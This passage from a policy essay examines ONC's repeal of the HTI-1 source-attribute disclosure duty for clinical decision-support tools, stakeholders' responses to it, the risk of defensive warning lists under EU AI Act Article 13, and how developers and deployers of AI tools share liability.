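Before repealing the duty, ONC could have asked developers for better evidence, such as counts of visits to the source attributes. It used similar evidence in the same proposal to show that clinicians used another feature. That evidence came from developers' own test reports and included a count of 66 million medications that customers of Epic, a large supplier, had checked against outside records.

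Few clinicians probably opened the disclosures. Chrome users rarely followed the help link on security warnings, and a doctor treating a patient has even less time to read about training data. But the number of openings is a poor measure of their value. Five members of a hospital committee could protect every child in the children's ward by reading that a sepsis tool has never been tested on children and deciding not to use it there.

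The certification rule allows for such readers. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes software that lets "a limited set of identified users" activate the tools. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Sending the information through leaders is sensible because they can compare tools before anyone uses them on a patient.

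Some institutions appear to have used the rule. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI in hospitals, includes the attributes in its checklist for new clinical tools and reports that several major academic centres adopted model cards because of the rule. This is evidence that the rule influenced procedures, but it doesn't show that a hospital rejected a bad tool or treated patients better as a result.

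### Replies to the proposal

Most commenters opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association supported ONC's efforts to cut duplicate requirements but disagreed with removing the cards. The association's objection is important because hospitals were the deployers that the cards were supposed to help.

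The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned that less clarity about whether tools suit particular patients could weaken clinicians' trust and raise liability costs. If the rule needed changing, the ACP wanted a replacement with stricter oversight for riskier tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they could show whether a tool was likely to give biased results.

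The most informative criticism came from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a research and education society. RSNA (2026) supported the repeal because the prescribed formats burdened developers without giving users what they needed to understand a tool or judge how well it worked. If radiologists could not use the information, the problem was what the cards contained as well as how they were delivered. The American College of Radiology (ACR) generally supported transparency for qualified users.

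Developers had argued for the change before ONC proposed it. They called the unequal treatment of certified and uncertified companies "simply unacceptable", according to the Federal Register. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms. Its members had a fair complaint, because a hospital needs to know where a sepsis alert fails, regardless of who sells it. But the repeal makes treatment more equal by removing information about certified tools, without adding any about uncertified ones.

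ONC could have kept a shorter card for purchasing teams, limited to out-of-scope uses, performance in tested groups and known failure conditions. This would have addressed some of the objections about burden and readability. A hospital that still wants this information will have to require it in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital groups may be able to do that, but a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a major supplier.

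### Usable instructions or defensive lists

A legal duty to disclose can encourage developers to list everything, because they may be penalised for omitting a failure but lose almost nothing by adding an unnecessary warning. Article 13 requires instructions to be both complete and concise, but a developer worried about penalties has reason to favour completeness.

A long list of warnings becomes useless if each one calls for extra work. Suppose the developer of a CV-screening tool lists 20 circumstances in which it may fail, each independently applying to one application in ten. About 88% of applications will match at least one (1 − 0.9^20), so a recruiter who follows the instructions will check nearly all of them. With three circumstances, the share falls to about 27%, which a recruiter could realistically check.

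Laws are more likely to produce usable disclosures when they require specific measurements and someone checks them. FDA's labelling rule for the eye-disease test requires a trial summary and accuracy figures, and FDA reviewed the label before the test went on sale. HTI-1 required performance information but no particular measures, and radiologists found the resulting information unhelpful. These are only two cases, and a test for one disease is much easier to describe than hundreds of hospital tools.

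The AI Act falls between the two. Article 13 requires tested accuracy figures, but for most Annex III systems, including CV screening, developers assess their own compliance before sale. Authorities can inspect the instructions later. They could discourage defensive lists of warnings by asking what test result supports each one and what the deployer should do about it. A warning that has neither a supporting test result nor a recommended action belongs in a short general caution.

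Deployers can also collect evidence that developers have not given them. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which an AI in Texas approved 62% of requests for treatment, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals. Some reviewers may have had more information than the AI, so not every reversal was necessarily an AI error. But a hospital or employer that records reversals by type of case can find failure classes, and EU deployers have a further reason to do so because Article 26 requires them to monitor their systems.

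### When a deployer ignores an instruction

An employer that ignored the career-break instruction would breach Article 26 of the AI Act and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The same maximum applies to a developer whose instructions do not meet the requirements of Article 13. These fines go to the state. Whether a rejected applicant gets compensation depends mainly on other law, such as national rules on discrimination.

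The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injuries and property damage caused by software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it was defective, but a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. A deployer's mistake does not normally reduce what the maker owes the injured person, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the deployer. A developer that could have fixed a dangerous failure therefore cannot rely on having disclosed it to avoid liability. This is consistent with the order of safety measures in the first section and the Benavides verdict, in which a US jury held Tesla partly responsible despite its warnings.

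After the repeal, US hospitals must still comply with the federal rule against discrimination in health care, but they have lost a guaranteed source of the information they need to do so. An ONC leaflet had presented the source attributes as a way to help clinicians comply with that rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the discrimination rule. But FDA does not review many of these tools. If a patient is harmed, a hospital that never received a warning may find it easier to argue that it was not careless, but harder to show that the developer knew of the fault.

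A specific instruction makes the responsibilities of the developer and the deployer clearer. It proves that the developer knew about the failure, but also that it told the deployer what to do. An employer that skipped the career-break check would have a weak defence, whereas one told only that "accuracy may vary" could reasonably say it had nothing to act on.

Developers could try to shift all the responsibility to employers by instructing them to read every application in full. Any employer that used the tool to save time would then be in breach of the instructions. Regulators and courts should give such an instruction little weight if the developer advertised the tool as a way to avoid that reading, because employers could not follow the instruction and still get the advertised benefit.
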